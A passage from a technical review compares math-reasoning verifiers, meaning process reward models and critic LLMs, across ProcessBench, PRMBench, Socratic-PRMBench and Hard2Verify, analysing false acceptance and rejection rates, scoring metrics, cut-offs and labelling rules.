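Two papers from 2026 also report both accuracies. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, trained PRMs partly on planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks in a given order. A program can label each move by exact rules, checking whether it is legal and whether it brings the goal closer. Zhou and colleagues tested general models as critics and tried to control how strict the models were. The table gives results on the MATH subset, starting with the two PRMs from 2025.

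| Verifier | First error located | Sound solutions accepted | False rejection | False acceptance, at most | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 68.0% | 90.4% | 9.6% | 32.0% | 77.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 74.2% | 88.2% | 11.8% | 25.8% | 80.6 |
| PRM800K, graded scores | 60.8% | 74.4% | 25.6% | 39.2% | 66.9 |
| PRM800K, graded scores, with puzzles | 67.2% | 73.4% | 26.6% | 32.8% | 70.1 |
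| Qwen3-1.7B, standard prompt | 14.5% | 84.2% | 15.8% | 85.5% | 24.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, standard prompt | 58.4% | 83.0% | 17.0% | 41.6% | 68.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, critical prompt | 66.8% | 85.0% | 15.0% | 33.2% | 74.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, critical prompt and steering | 68.7% | 86.9% | 13.1% | 31.3% | 76.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 68.5% | 86.9% | 13.1% | 31.5% | 76.6 |

None of these verifiers matches o1-mini's 83.5% and 95.1% from 2024. This is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026, because neither 2026 paper tests a frontier model. Zhou and colleagues ran Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B with extended reasoning turned off, and Pisano and Navigli built their PRMs on open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

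Repeat tests of the same model don't always agree. In single runs of Qwen2.5-72B, Zheng and colleagues measured 45.3% and 91.9%, and Zhou and colleagues got similar results of 45.8% and 91.4%. But Llama-3.3-70B located 38.4% of errors in the first study and 46.0% in the second. That 7.6-point gap is as large as many of the gains researchers report for new methods.

The way a PRM learns from its labels can shift the balance between the two errors. PRM800K labels steps as good, neutral or bad. Zheng and colleagues merged neutral with good and trained their PRM on two classes. Pisano and Navigli started from the same model and data but kept all three labels and trained the PRM to predict a graded score. Their PRM located 60.8% of first errors, compared with 48.0% for the two-class version, but its false rejection rate was 25.6% rather than 9.9%. Its balanced F1 was about four points higher,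 but it could easily be worse for someone whose solutions are mostly correct, because it rejects more correct solutions.

Adding the planning puzzles helped most where the original labels were poorest. A PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data located 20.0% of first errors without the puzzles and 34.7% with them, but the share of correct solutions it accepted fell from 96.8% to 88.9%. The puzzles changed both rates by little more than a percentage point for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which was already the strongest PRM of its size.

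Results also depend on the prompt. The critical prompt in the table tells the model to be "as critical as possible" and to check each step by recalculating or by other means. With it, Qwen3-8B located more errors and rejected slightly fewer sound solutions. Qwen3-1.7B located only 3.5 points more errors, while its false rejection rate rose from 15.8% to 41.6%, so the prompt evidently made the smaller model more likely to reject steps without making it much better at checking them.

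Zhou and colleagues also adjusted the strictness of Qwen3-8B by changing its internal activations. They recorded the activations just before the model passed a wrong step and just before it correctly rejected one, averaged each set, and took the difference. Adding this difference to the activations while the model judged new solutions made it stricter. At the best setting, false acceptances on MATH fell by a third. This count includes only flawed solutions that the model declared free of errors, and excludes those where it placed the error at the wrong step. A second adjustment, built the same way from sound solutions, made the model more lenient and cut false rejections by 56.5%.

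Each adjustment, when applied to every solution, reduced one error but increased the other. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier to predict from the model's activations whether a solution was sound, and used its prediction to choose between the stricter and the more lenient adjustment. This is the steering in the table, and it improved both accuracies by about two points over the critical prompt alone.

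The solutions in ProcessBench date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models write solutions differently. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* that modern reasoning models can notice a mistake and repair it later in the same solution. They train a PRM to estimate the probability that each step breaks valid reasoning and the probability that it repairs an earlier error. ProcessBench requires a verifier to name the first error even if a later step corrects it, so a verifier that judged such a solution sound overall would be marked as falsely accepting it.

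## Labelling every step: PRMBench

ProcessBench stops at the first mistake, so it cannot show how a verifier treats later steps. PRMBench, which Song and colleagues released in January 2025, labels every step, with 83,456 labels across 6,216 solutions. A verifier judges each step separately, so subtracting the percentage of wrong steps the verifier catches from 100% gives its false acceptance rate. The same calculation on ProcessBench gives only an upper bound.

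### Errors written to order

Song and colleagues created the errors in PRMBench by having GPT-4o modify correct solutions from PRM800K. Each prompt gave GPT-4o a problem, its answer, a correct solution and one kind of error to introduce. GPT-4o could change the question, alter steps or add new ones, as long as the result looked plausible but was wrong. It also had to list the wrong steps in its new version, and that list provided the labels.

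PRMBench has nine categories. Eight contain errors, and the ninth contains only correct solutions, to test whether a verifier accepts different ways of reaching the same answer.

| Category | What the solution contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Steps that add nothing | Working out 1.50 ÷ 1200 a second time |
| Circular logic | Reasoning that returns to its starting point | Assuming that an expression equals 2 in order to confirm it |
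| Counterfactual step | A claim that contradicts known facts or the problem | Adding a 10% fee that the problem does not mention |
| Step contradiction | A conflict with another step | Using x² = x − 1 after deriving x² = x + 1 |
| Domain inconsistency | A rule that holds elsewhere but not here | Replacing x³ with the cube root of x |
| Confident error | A false claim stated with unwarranted certainty | "Correcting" a right answer of 1,250 to 12,500 |
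| Missing condition | A requirement that the solution ignores | Solving (√(x − 3))² = 5 without requiring x ≥ 3, which lets in x = −2 |
| Deception | A subtly altered claim that looks right | Applying the ordinary mean value theorem to a vector function |
| Several solutions | No errors | Two correct ways to find the price of a pencil |

Five volunteers with bachelor's degrees checked a tenth of the solutions. They judged more than 92% of the changes to be correct, meaning that the new version was plausible and wrong in the intended way. If that sample was typical, up to 8% of the solutions, or about 500, may contain a bad change. The volunteers judged each change as a whole and did not check the label on every step.

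### What counts as a wrong step

PRMBench instructed GPT-4o to label only steps it had modified as wrong. An unmodified step therefore counts as sound even if it builds on the inserted error. Hard2Verify counts such a step as wrong, so a verifier that followed its rule would make false rejections in PRMBench.

PRMBench counts some true steps as wrong. Song and colleagues print in full one 16-step solution to a problem that asks for the product of four terms such as 1 + cos(π/8). The first seven steps correctly reduce the product to sin²(π/8) × sin²(3π/8). GPT-4o then inserted a detour through the formula for a sum of sines, which doesn't help with a product. Steps 8 to 15 all count as wrong, but step 9 only states the formula, a true identity, step 14 is a remark that the detour doesn't help, and step 15 gives the right answer, 1/8. The only false values are in steps 12 and 13, which give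 √2 for an expression equal to about 1.31.

Gemini 2.0 Thinking, an early Google reasoning model, accepted five of those eight steps. All five count as false acceptances under PRMBench's labels, but three of those five steps contain no false statement.

PRMBench's use of artificial errors is open to objection. Zheng and colleagues say an advantage of ProcessBench is that its solutions came from many models trying to solve the problems, which makes them closer to what a verifier will meet in use. They did not measure whether inserted errors are easier or harder for verifiers to catch, and PRMBench's own examples suggest that the bias could go either way. In the contradiction example, the altered step begins with the words "Incorrectly substitute", which makes the error easy to spot. The harmless steps in the sine example make errors seem harder to catch, because they raise the measured false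 acceptance rate. GPT-4o was also among the models tested, on errors it had written itself.

Because the researchers insert errors into correct solutions, they know what went wrong and roughly where, whereas the experts who labelled ProcessBench often disagreed about the location of a natural error. But the mix of errors reflects what the researchers requested, so an average over PRMBench's categories may not match the rate on solutions that a generator produces unprompted.

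### PRMScore

PRMBench ranks verifiers by PRMScore, a weighted sum of two F1 scores, one with sound steps as the positive class and the other with wrong steps. Song and colleagues leave the weights as symbols in their formula, but the published results fit equal weights. *SOCRATIC-PRMBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same score and sets both weights to 0.5.

PRMScore = (F1 on sound steps + F1 on wrong steps) ÷ 2

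From PRMBench's base rate (2.1 wrong steps out of 13.4) one can work out the score of a verifier that never reads the solution.

| Policy | F1 on sound steps | F1 on wrong steps | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every step | 91.5 | 0 | 45.7 |
| Reject every step | 0 | 27.1 | 13.5 |
| Toss a coin | 62.8 | 23.9 | 43.3 |
| Reject 15.7% of steps at random | 84.3 | 15.7 | 50.0 |

A verifier that accepts every step gets a PRMScore of about 46, while one that rejects every step gets about 14, so the metric strongly favours lenient verifiers. CriticBench's F1 favours strict ones.

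Song and colleagues give 50 as the score for random guessing and describe some PRMs as worse than random. But accepting or rejecting each step by a fair coin flip would score only 43. To reach 50, a random guesser would have to reject steps at the same rate as they are actually wrong. The original Math-Shepherd PRM scores 47.0, which is below 50 but higher than both coin flipping and a verifier that accepts every step.

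Three volunteers with bachelor's degrees scored 83.8 on 450 solutions, compared with 68.8 for the best models. At the usual base rate, a verifier that wrongly rejected 5% of sound steps and accepted 27% of wrong ones would score about 84. The volunteers therefore seem to have missed a fair number of the errors or disagreed with the labels.

### Error rates on single steps

The appendix to the PRMBench paper reports accuracy on right and wrong steps separately for 25 verifiers. The table gives the averages and some individual results, along with the two error rates, which are calculated by subtracting each accuracy from 100%.

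| Verifier | Sound steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | False rejection | False acceptance | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 PRMs | 82.4% | 35.5% | 17.6% | 64.5% | 57.7 |
| Average of 7 open critic models | 90.3% | 24.2% | 9.7% | 75.8% | 56.8 |
| Average of 4 proprietary critic models | 85.3% | 55.2% | 14.7% | 44.8% | 67.6 |
| Math-Shepherd | 51.5% | 61.1% | 48.5% | 38.9% | 47.0 |
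| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 4.5% | 78.8% | 60.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 93.8% | 38.7% | 6.2% | 61.3% | 68.2 |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 58.2% | 17.1% | 41.8% | 66.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking | 89.0% | 49.8% | 11.0% | 50.2% | 68.8 |
| o1-mini* | 86.9% | 55.4% | 13.1% | 44.6% | 68.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1* | 83.1% | 60.5% | 16.9% | 39.5% | 67.8 |

*Tested on only 394 solutions, to save money.

Every verifier in the table except Math-Shepherd accepted wrong steps far more often than it rejected sound ones. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from January 2025, raised the average for open critic models. It caught 60.5% of the wrong steps, while the other six averaged about 18%. One of those six, MetaMath-13B, accepted 94.4% of sound steps and 93.7% of wrong ones. It could hardly tell them apart, but it still scored 49.4.

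PRMScore and balanced F1 can rank two verifiers in opposite orders. ReasonEval-7B beats Math-Shepherd by 13 points on PRMScore, although it misses nearly four fifths of the wrong steps. Its balanced F1 is 34.7, compared with 55.9 for Math-Shepherd. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B is slightly ahead of GPT-4o on PRMScore, but its balanced F1 is 54.8, compared with 68.4 for GPT-4o.

Sound steps outnumber wrong ones by more than five to one. In 1,000 typical steps, GPT-4o would catch about 91 of the 157 wrong ones but also reject 144 sound ones, so most of the steps it rejected would be sound. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B would catch only 61 wrong steps and reject 52 sound ones. Which model is better depends on how much harm it does to reject a sound step, and balanced F1 does not measure how many sound steps a model rejects for each wrong one it catches.

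Many of the false rejections seem to happen in solutions that contain an error somewhere. In the category with only correct solutions, GPT-4o scores 99.2. Whether that figure is an F1 or the share of steps accepted, GPT-4o rejected fewer than 2% of the steps in this category, compared with 17.1% of sound steps in the whole benchmark. Math-Shepherd rejected at most a quarter, compared with nearly half overall. Part of the difference may come from the way language models wrote the alternative solutions in this category. It would also arise if verifiers often reject unaltered steps that rest on an inserted mistake, because PRMBench counts those steps as sound.

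### Which errors get through

A redundant step can be mathematically correct. If a solution works out 1.50 ÷ 1200 twice, the second calculation is unnecessary but correct, so an annotator following ProcessBench's definition of an error would have no reason to mark it. PRMBench counts a verifier's acceptance of that step as a false acceptance. Circular logic is harder to classify. Song and colleagues treat it as a form of redundancy, but a solution that assumes its own conclusion has not proved it.

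The next table shows the false acceptance rate in each category for three verifiers. The DeepSeek-R1 figures are based on an average of about 44 solutions per category, so differences of several points may be due to chance.

| Category | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | 94.6% | 29.6% | 46.7% |
| Circular logic | 77.2% | 33.8% | 42.7% |
| Counterfactual step | 49.4% | 44.6% | 31.0% |
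| Step contradiction | 45.5% | 25.7% | 34.3% |
| Domain inconsistency | 41.3% | 19.6% | 15.9% |
| Confident error | 35.9% | 43.5% | 21.9% |
| Missing condition | 75.9% | 65.3% | 56.3% |
| Deception | 55.7% | 60.7% | 45.9% |

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B caught only 5.4% of redundant steps but 50.6% of counterfactual ones. Its training labels concerned correctness, so it was not trained to reject steps that were true but unnecessary. The critic models had an advantage because they were prompted to score each step for redundancy as well as validity. GPT-4o caught 70.4% of the redundant steps, but it also rejected 33.5% of the sound steps in the same solutions, compared with 9.5% to 18.7% in the six categories from counterfactual steps to deception.

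Those six categories are a fairer measure of how often a verifier passes bad mathematics. The unweighted average of their false acceptance rates is 50.6% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, 43.2% for GPT-4o and 34.2% for DeepSeek-R1. The gap between the Qwen PRM and GPT-4o is about seven points on these categories but almost 20 points over the whole benchmark, so much of the PRM's apparent weakness is a failure to flag redundancy and circular logic.

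Missing conditions are the hardest of the six for all three verifiers, probably because the error is an omission. In the example from the table of categories, a generator that ignores the requirement x ≥ 3 can solve the remaining equation correctly and still get a false solution, x = −2.

PRMBench shows little sign that confident wording helps errors slip past verifiers. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B caught 64.1% of the confident errors, its best result in any category, and DeepSeek-R1 caught 78.1%. GPT-4o caught 56.5%, about the same as for counterfactual steps. These rates don't isolate the effect of tone, though, because GPT-4o did not write the same errors in both a confident and a hesitant version. In the example that Song and colleagues print, the solution correctly calculates 1,250, then changes the result to 12,500 "after a closer look" and attributes the difference to an earlier miscalculation.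 A verifier could catch that error from the conflict between the two values, whatever the tone.

### Socratic-PRMBench

Li and colleagues built a second benchmark of inserted errors, this time sorted by the pattern of reasoning in which the error occurs. The six patterns are restating the problem, splitting it into parts, gathering information, deducing, checking earlier work and combining results. A specially trained version of Qwen2.5-72B wrote solutions with each step tagged by pattern. GPT-4o checked the solutions, then inserted 20 types of error.

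Gemini 2.5 Pro then removed any solution that did not seem to contain the intended error, leaving 2,995. Three volunteers repeated this check on a tenth of the data and agreed with Gemini 93.3% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also one of the models tested, and removing solutions whose intended error it failed to detect may have helped its score.

| Verifier | Sound steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | False rejection | False acceptance | PRMScore |
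|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 87.3% | 35.7% | 12.7% | 64.3% | 61.9 |
| Math-Shepherd | 73.3% | 56.0% | 26.7% | 44.0% | 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 90.8% | 42.9% | 9.2% | 57.1% | 68.0 |
| GPT-4o | 83.0% | 57.5% | 17.0% | 42.5% | 70.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 62.8% | 16.4% | 37.2% | 73.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 83.9% | 63.1% | 16.1% | 36.9% | 73.8 |
| o3-mini | 82.6% | 69.0% | 17.4% | 31.0% | 75.7 |

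GPT-4o's two rates are within a percentage point of its PRMBench rates, but its PRMScore is four points higher because a larger share of the steps here are wrong (about 34%, or 3.0 out of 8.7), which makes each rejection more likely to be right. Accepting every step would earn a PRMScore of about 40 here, compared with 46 on PRMBench. PRMScores from the two benchmarks are therefore not comparable, but the underlying rates roughly are.

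The critic models all rejected between 16% and 18% of sound steps, but the share of wrong steps they passed ranged from 42.5% for GPT-4o down to 31.0% for o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025. The reasoning models did better than GPT-4o because they caught more errors at almost the same rate of false alarms. These are the newest verifiers in either benchmark's published tables, and all are from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform.

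Redundancy was again hard to catch. When the error was in a step that combined earlier results, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 96.9 on unsound conclusions but 56.9 on redundant ones. Li and colleagues suggest that verifiers rely too much on surface patterns, which look normal in redundant steps. A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that a redundant step may contain nothing false.

### Early and late errors

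PRMBench's inserted errors fall most often on step 5. Song and colleagues compared how well four verifiers caught wrong steps at different positions. Each of the two proprietary critic models did about equally well at every position, while Math-Shepherd and ReasonEval-7B were better at catching errors in later steps.

This doesn't necessarily mean that these PRMs judge late steps better. If a PRM's scores fall as a solution gets longer, it will catch more late errors but also reject more sound late steps, and this comparison covers only wrong steps. In the sine example, both PRMs gave low scores to the last step, which counts as sound. One solution is weak evidence, but it shows why we would also need the false rejection rate at each position.

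Li and colleagues compared where errors occur with where verifiers report them. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and o3-mini tended to report errors too late. Math-Shepherd tended to report them too early, which suggests that it often rejects correct steps near the start.

The position of an error may also explain another of their findings. Almost all the verifiers did worse on errors in restating the problem, splitting it up and gathering information than on errors in the other three patterns. Li and colleagues attribute this to training data, in which they think deduction is over-represented. But the errors in those first three patterns also tend to come earlier. On average, the first wrong step is step 1.5 when the error is in restating the problem and step 7.2 when it is in combining results. The published scores don't separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of position.

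A wrong step can also be harder to catch because another wrong step came before it. PRMBench's appendix has a column headed "First", which appears to give the share of first wrong steps caught. That share is 48.5% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which caught 38.7% of all wrong steps. The two figures for counterfactual errors are 66.9% and 50.6%. The PRM must therefore have caught a smaller share of the later wrong steps, some of which follow correctly from the first mistake. Llemma-PRM800k-7B, an older PRM, showed the opposite pattern, catching 22.2% of first wrong steps and 48.5% of all wrong steps.

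### How the cut-off trades one error for the other

PRMBench applies a cut-off specified for each model. The sine example shows how much can depend on that cut-off. Song and colleagues print the scores that two PRMs gave to all 16 of its steps, of which eight count as sound and eight as wrong. A cut-off of 50 on their 100-point scale reproduces the published accuracies for this solution. The other rows show the results with higher cut-offs.

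| Cut-off | Math-Shepherd: sound accepted | Math-Shepherd: wrong caught | ReasonEval-7B: sound accepted | ReasonEval-7B: wrong caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| 75 | 7 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| 80 | 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

With a cut-off of 50, Math-Shepherd looks almost useless on this solution. With a cut-off of 75, it catches five more wrong steps without rejecting any more sound ones, because it scored most of the wrong steps slightly lower than the sound ones. The same change makes ReasonEval-7B catch four more wrong steps but also reject three more sound ones. Choosing a cut-off after seeing the labels is cheating, and a value that suits one solution may be bad for others. Over the whole benchmark, Math-Shepherd already rejects nearly half of the sound steps, and a higher cut-off would make it reject more.

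The published results differ most for Skywork-PRM-7B, an open PRM built on a Qwen model. The PRMBench paper gives two sets of figures for it, and Li and colleagues, who ran the model with PRMBench's software, report a third on their data.

| Where the result appears | Sound steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | False rejection | False acceptance | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRMBench, main text | 30.1% | 79.7% | 69.9% | 20.3% | 36.2 |
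| PRMBench, appendix | 88.5% | 42.7% | 11.5% | 57.3% | 65.1 |
| Li and colleagues | 22.7% | 93.0% | 77.3% | 7.0% | 43.6 |

This PRM rejects more than two thirds of sound steps in the main text's table and is one of the worst verifiers tested. In the appendix's table, it is lenient and close to the best PRMs. Neither table comes with an explanation of the difference. A lower cut-off in the appendix would produce this pattern, because the PRM would then reject fewer sound steps and accept more wrong ones. The smaller Skywork PRM changed in the same way, and its PRMScore rose from 31.7 to 61.1. The scores of the other PRMs in both tables moved by at most a tenth of a point, so the cause is probably specific to the Skywork models, either their cut-off or the way the software read their scores.

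In September 2025 the leaderboard on the PRMBench project page still gave the older score of 36.2 for Skywork-PRM-7B. The appendix mixes the two sets of figures. The PRM accepts 24.9% of sound steps in the counterfactual category and 87.7% in the step contradiction category. PRMBench's category averages for PRMs combine both sets, so they are best avoided.

ProcessBench has a better-documented case with the same PRM. Zheng and colleagues first tested the PRM with the cut-off they had chosen on GSM8K. They then used the best cut-off for each subset to estimate the PRM's best possible performance.

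| Subset | First error located, GSM8K cut-off | First error located, own cut-off | Sound solutions accepted, GSM8K cut-off | Sound solutions accepted, own cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 43.8% | 44.1% | 69.2% | 70.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 17.9% | 18.9% | 31.9% | 48.1% |
| Omni-MATH | 14.0% | 14.4% | 41.9% | 58.1% |

On the two olympiad-level subsets, choosing new cut-offs reduced false rejections by about 16 percentage points. The new cut-offs must have been lower, since more sound solutions passed. The PRM also located slightly more errors. In a first-error task, a false alarm before the real error makes the verifier's answer wrong, and removing such false alarms made up for the errors that the lower cut-offs missed. When a verifier labels every step, as in PRMBench, lowering the cut-off cannot raise the share of wrong steps caught, because an early false alarm does not affect the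 score on later steps.

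## Steps that must be justified as well as correct: Hard2Verify

Hard2Verify, like PRMBench, has a label on every step. GPT-4o wrote PRMBench's errors on request, but Hard2Verify's are mistakes that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 made while trying to solve olympiad problems. Pandit and colleagues at Salesforce released Hard2Verify in October 2025 and presented it in July 2026 at ACL, a computational linguistics conference.

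Hard2Verify uses 80 problems from ten competition papers and shortlists that appeared in 2024 or later. Shortlists for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) supplied 39 of the problems, and the Putnam, a North American contest for university students, supplied 12. The three models attempted the problems without web search or a code interpreter. The researchers dropped attempts with defects, such as those written as a few long, dense steps, which left 200 solutions. For 78.5% of these, the problem is open-ended, so a verifier cannot judge the solution by comparing its final answer with one memorized in training.

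The labelling took more than 500 hours. Of the 52 annotators, 35 had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. The annotators had the official solutions at hand and spent an average of 90 minutes grading each solution. They then reviewed the labels in three further rounds. They could consult language models, so some labels may reflect the models' mistakes.

Of the 1,860 steps in Hard2Verify, 780 (42%) are wrong, compared with about 16% in PRMBench. Only 42 of the 200 solutions have no wrong steps (calculated from the published rates).

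### A higher standard for each step

Annotators marked a step correct only if it followed from the problem and from earlier correct steps. If the step used a theorem, they checked that the theorem's conditions held and that the solution applied its conclusion correctly. A remark that a second case "follows similarly" passed only if the earlier argument carried over. When a solution omitted a case, there was no sentence for that case to mark wrong, so annotators marked wrong the step that stated the incomplete result, or the last step if the gap was in the proof as a whole. Any step that relied on a wrong step was also marked wrong, as in the example where 1 + 1 = 3.

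Hard2Verify's annotators were told to record every error, however minor. Other benchmarks are less strict. In ProcessBench, a missing justification counts as an error only if it affects whether the solution holds. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) distinguishes a "fatal" error, which breaks the proof, from recoverable errors that come before it.

A training experiment suggests how much such conventions matter. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had Claude models write proofs in which each sentence was paired with a version in Lean, a formal language that a computer can check. If a line failed the check because of faulty mathematics, they labelled the matching sentence and everything after it as wrong. They then trained a small verifier on these labels and an identical one on PRM800K's human labels. The verifier trained on the Lean-based labels was 9.7 points better at judging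 whole solutions in Hard2Verify but 8.1 points worse on ProcessBench.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think most of the ProcessBench deficit comes from the labels, because their rule rejects true but unjustified steps that ProcessBench may count as sound. They have not tested this directly, and PRM800K also has the advantage that its problems resemble those in ProcessBench. But the verifier from a longer training run did flag a step before the labelled error in more and more ProcessBench solutions (158, 236 and then 379 at three successive points in training), although the training data also changed between the first two points.

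### How the standard raises false acceptance

The rule about inherited errors affects most of the wrong steps. The 158 flawed solutions contain 780 wrong steps, and 622 of these (80%) come after the first error in their solution. Some of the later steps contain new mistakes and others are wrong only because they rely on an earlier wrong step, but the labels do not distinguish between the two.

A verifier that catches every first error but judges each later step without regard to earlier errors could have a false acceptance rate of 80%. If all 622 later wrong steps were wrong only because they relied on an earlier error, it would catch only 158 of the 780 wrong steps.

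The rule also makes one oversight count several times, whereas ProcessBench would count it once. A flawed solution contains 4.9 wrong steps on average, so a verifier that misses the first error and accepts every later step makes about five false acceptances.

Critic models get one prompt for labelling every step and another for finding the first error. Both include this rule, but neither includes an instruction to reject a step for lack of justification or specifies which step to mark when a case is missing. Under both prompts, a step must be mathematically correct and logically consistent with what came before. A true claim with no proof can meet both conditions, so a critic model that takes the prompt literally may accept a step that the annotators rejected. Pandit and colleagues do not report how many of the 780 wrong steps are true claims with no proof.

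In one experiment in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2026, saw only the problem and a single step. It could not follow the inheritance rule because it could not tell whether the step rested on an earlier mistake. It caught fewer wrong steps than when it saw the whole solution, and a smaller share of its rejections were right. The experiment does not isolate the effect of inheritance, because the missing context also makes a step harder to judge in other ways.

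### Weak verifiers accept nearly everything

Pandit and colleagues tested 23 critic models and six PRMs, running reasoning models at their highest effort setting. The table shows step-level results for eight of them. The two error rates are derived by subtraction.

| Verifier | Sound steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | False rejection | False acceptance | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
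| GPT-5 | 94.35% | 78.72% | 5.65% | 21.28% | 85.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.15% | 78.59% | 11.85% | 21.41% | 83.09 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.54% | 61.67% | 5.46% | 38.33% | 74.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.50% | 43.72% | 2.50% | 56.28% | 60.37 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 97.04% | 36.54% | 2.96% | 63.46% | 53.09 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.50% | 22.14% | 10.50% | 77.86% | 35.50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.24% | 14.10% | 1.76% | 85.90% | 24.66 |
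| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.43% | 10.13% | 1.57% | 89.87% | 18.37 |

False acceptance rates range from 21% to 90%, while false rejection rates never exceed 12%. The low false rejection rates at the bottom of the table do not indicate skill. Llama-3.3-70B accepted 98% of the sound steps but also 90% of the wrong ones.

Among the stronger models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro caught almost the same share of wrong steps, but Gemini rejected 128 sound steps and GPT-5 only 61. The open model gpt-oss-120B rejected sound steps about as often as GPT-5 but missed nearly twice as many wrong ones.

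The inheritance rule cannot explain the worst results. GPT-4.1 accepted every step in 126 of the 158 flawed solutions, so in those cases it missed the original error as well as its consequences. The prompt did not state that steps must be justified, which may explain some of these misses, but the stronger models worked from the same prompt.

The false rejection rates may be slightly too high, because annotators also miss errors. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) reports a manual review of rejections on IMO-GradingBench, a set of olympiad proofs with human grades. When GPT-5 mini or a stronger model rejected a proof that the graders had marked correct, it had usually found a real, critical error. Smaller models made many unwarranted rejections. Hard2Verify's labels went through three rounds of review, which should leave fewer such mistakes, but some of the 61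 GPT-5 rejections counted as false could still be correct.

### A claim proved at a single point

Pandit and colleagues read the judgments of Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, on several IMO-level problems to see what verifiers overlook. The model repeatedly accepted claims that were only partially supported.

In solving a problem from the 2023 IMO shortlist, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two polynomial expressions were equal for one input, then treated them as equal in general and concluded that their coefficients must match. The annotators rejected the step because equality at one point does not make two polynomials identical.

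A simpler pair, x² and 2x − 1, shows why. Both equal 1 at x = 1, but the coefficient of x² is 1 in the first and 0 in the second, and at x = 3 their values are 9 and 5. To match coefficients, a proof must show that the expressions agree for every x, or at least at more points than their degree.

Seed-OSS-36B marked Gemini's step correct and did not mention that Gemini had generalized from one input to all inputs without justification. Recalculating would not have exposed the flaw, because the equality does hold for the input Gemini checked. The verifier had to check whether that one case was enough to support the general conclusion.

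In the second case, Claude Sonnet 4 overlooked some possible values of a real number α in a problem from the 2024 shortlist. It claimed that if α is not an even integer, then α = m + β, where m is odd and β is at least 2/3 but less than 1. The annotators objected that this ignores numbers for which m is even and β is between 0 and 1/3. One such number is 2.2, where m = 2 and β = 0.2. They also found that the solution did not properly justify its use of Weyl's equidistribution theorem, which concerns how evenly the fractional parts of a number's multiples are spread. Seed-OSS-36B accepted this step too.

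### Why the PRM figures cover fewer solutions

The PRMs' results appear to be based on half as many solutions as the critic models'. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B accepted 55.56% of sound solutions and rejected 78.05% of flawed ones, which correspond to 10 out of 18 and 64 out of 82. The other PRMs' rates fit the same totals, except for those of the two Skywork models, which fit 17 sound and 73 flawed solutions. The critic models' rates fit the full set of 42 sound and 158 flawed solutions.

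The likely reason is how Pandit and colleagues chose the PRMs' cut-offs. They drew 100 solutions at random, tried cut-offs from 0.1 to 0.9, and kept the one that gave the best harmonic mean of the balanced F1 scores on the three tasks. The published results could cover either those 100 solutions or the other 100, and the appendix does not make clear which. Testing the PRMs on the same solutions used to choose their cut-offs would inflate their scores. Pandit and colleagues also do not explain why ten solutions are missing from the Skywork results.

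There are so few sound solutions that a result of 10 out of 18 is compatible with a true rate from about 34% to 75%. The step-level rates are less affected by chance because each solution has about nine steps, but they too come from a different set of solutions than the critic models' rates.

### Rejecting a proof at the wrong step

Hard2Verify makes it possible to measure mislocation separately from false acceptance. ProcessBench's scores combine the two. A PRM scores each step once, and every task uses those scores. The PRM rejects a solution if any step scores below the cut-off, and the first such step is the one it predicts as the first error. The mislocation rate is therefore the share of flawed solutions it rejects minus the share in which it finds the first error.

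The same calculation works for critic models when they label every step, because Pandit and colleagues also report first-error scores based on those labels. They give only balanced accuracy and balanced F1 for these scores, but the share of first errors located equals twice the balanced accuracy minus the share of sound solutions accepted. For GPT-5, this is 2 × 76.72 − 85.71, or 67.7%.

The table divides the flawed solutions into three groups. In each row the percentages add up to 100, apart from rounding.

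| Verifier | First error located | Mislocation | False acceptance of the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 5.5% | 90.4% | 4.1% |
| UniversalPRM-7B | 24.4% | 57.3% | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 28.0% | 50.0% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5 | 67.7% | 25.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.3% | 39.2% | 9.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.1% | 34.8% | 41.1% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 20.3% | 27.2% | 52.5% |

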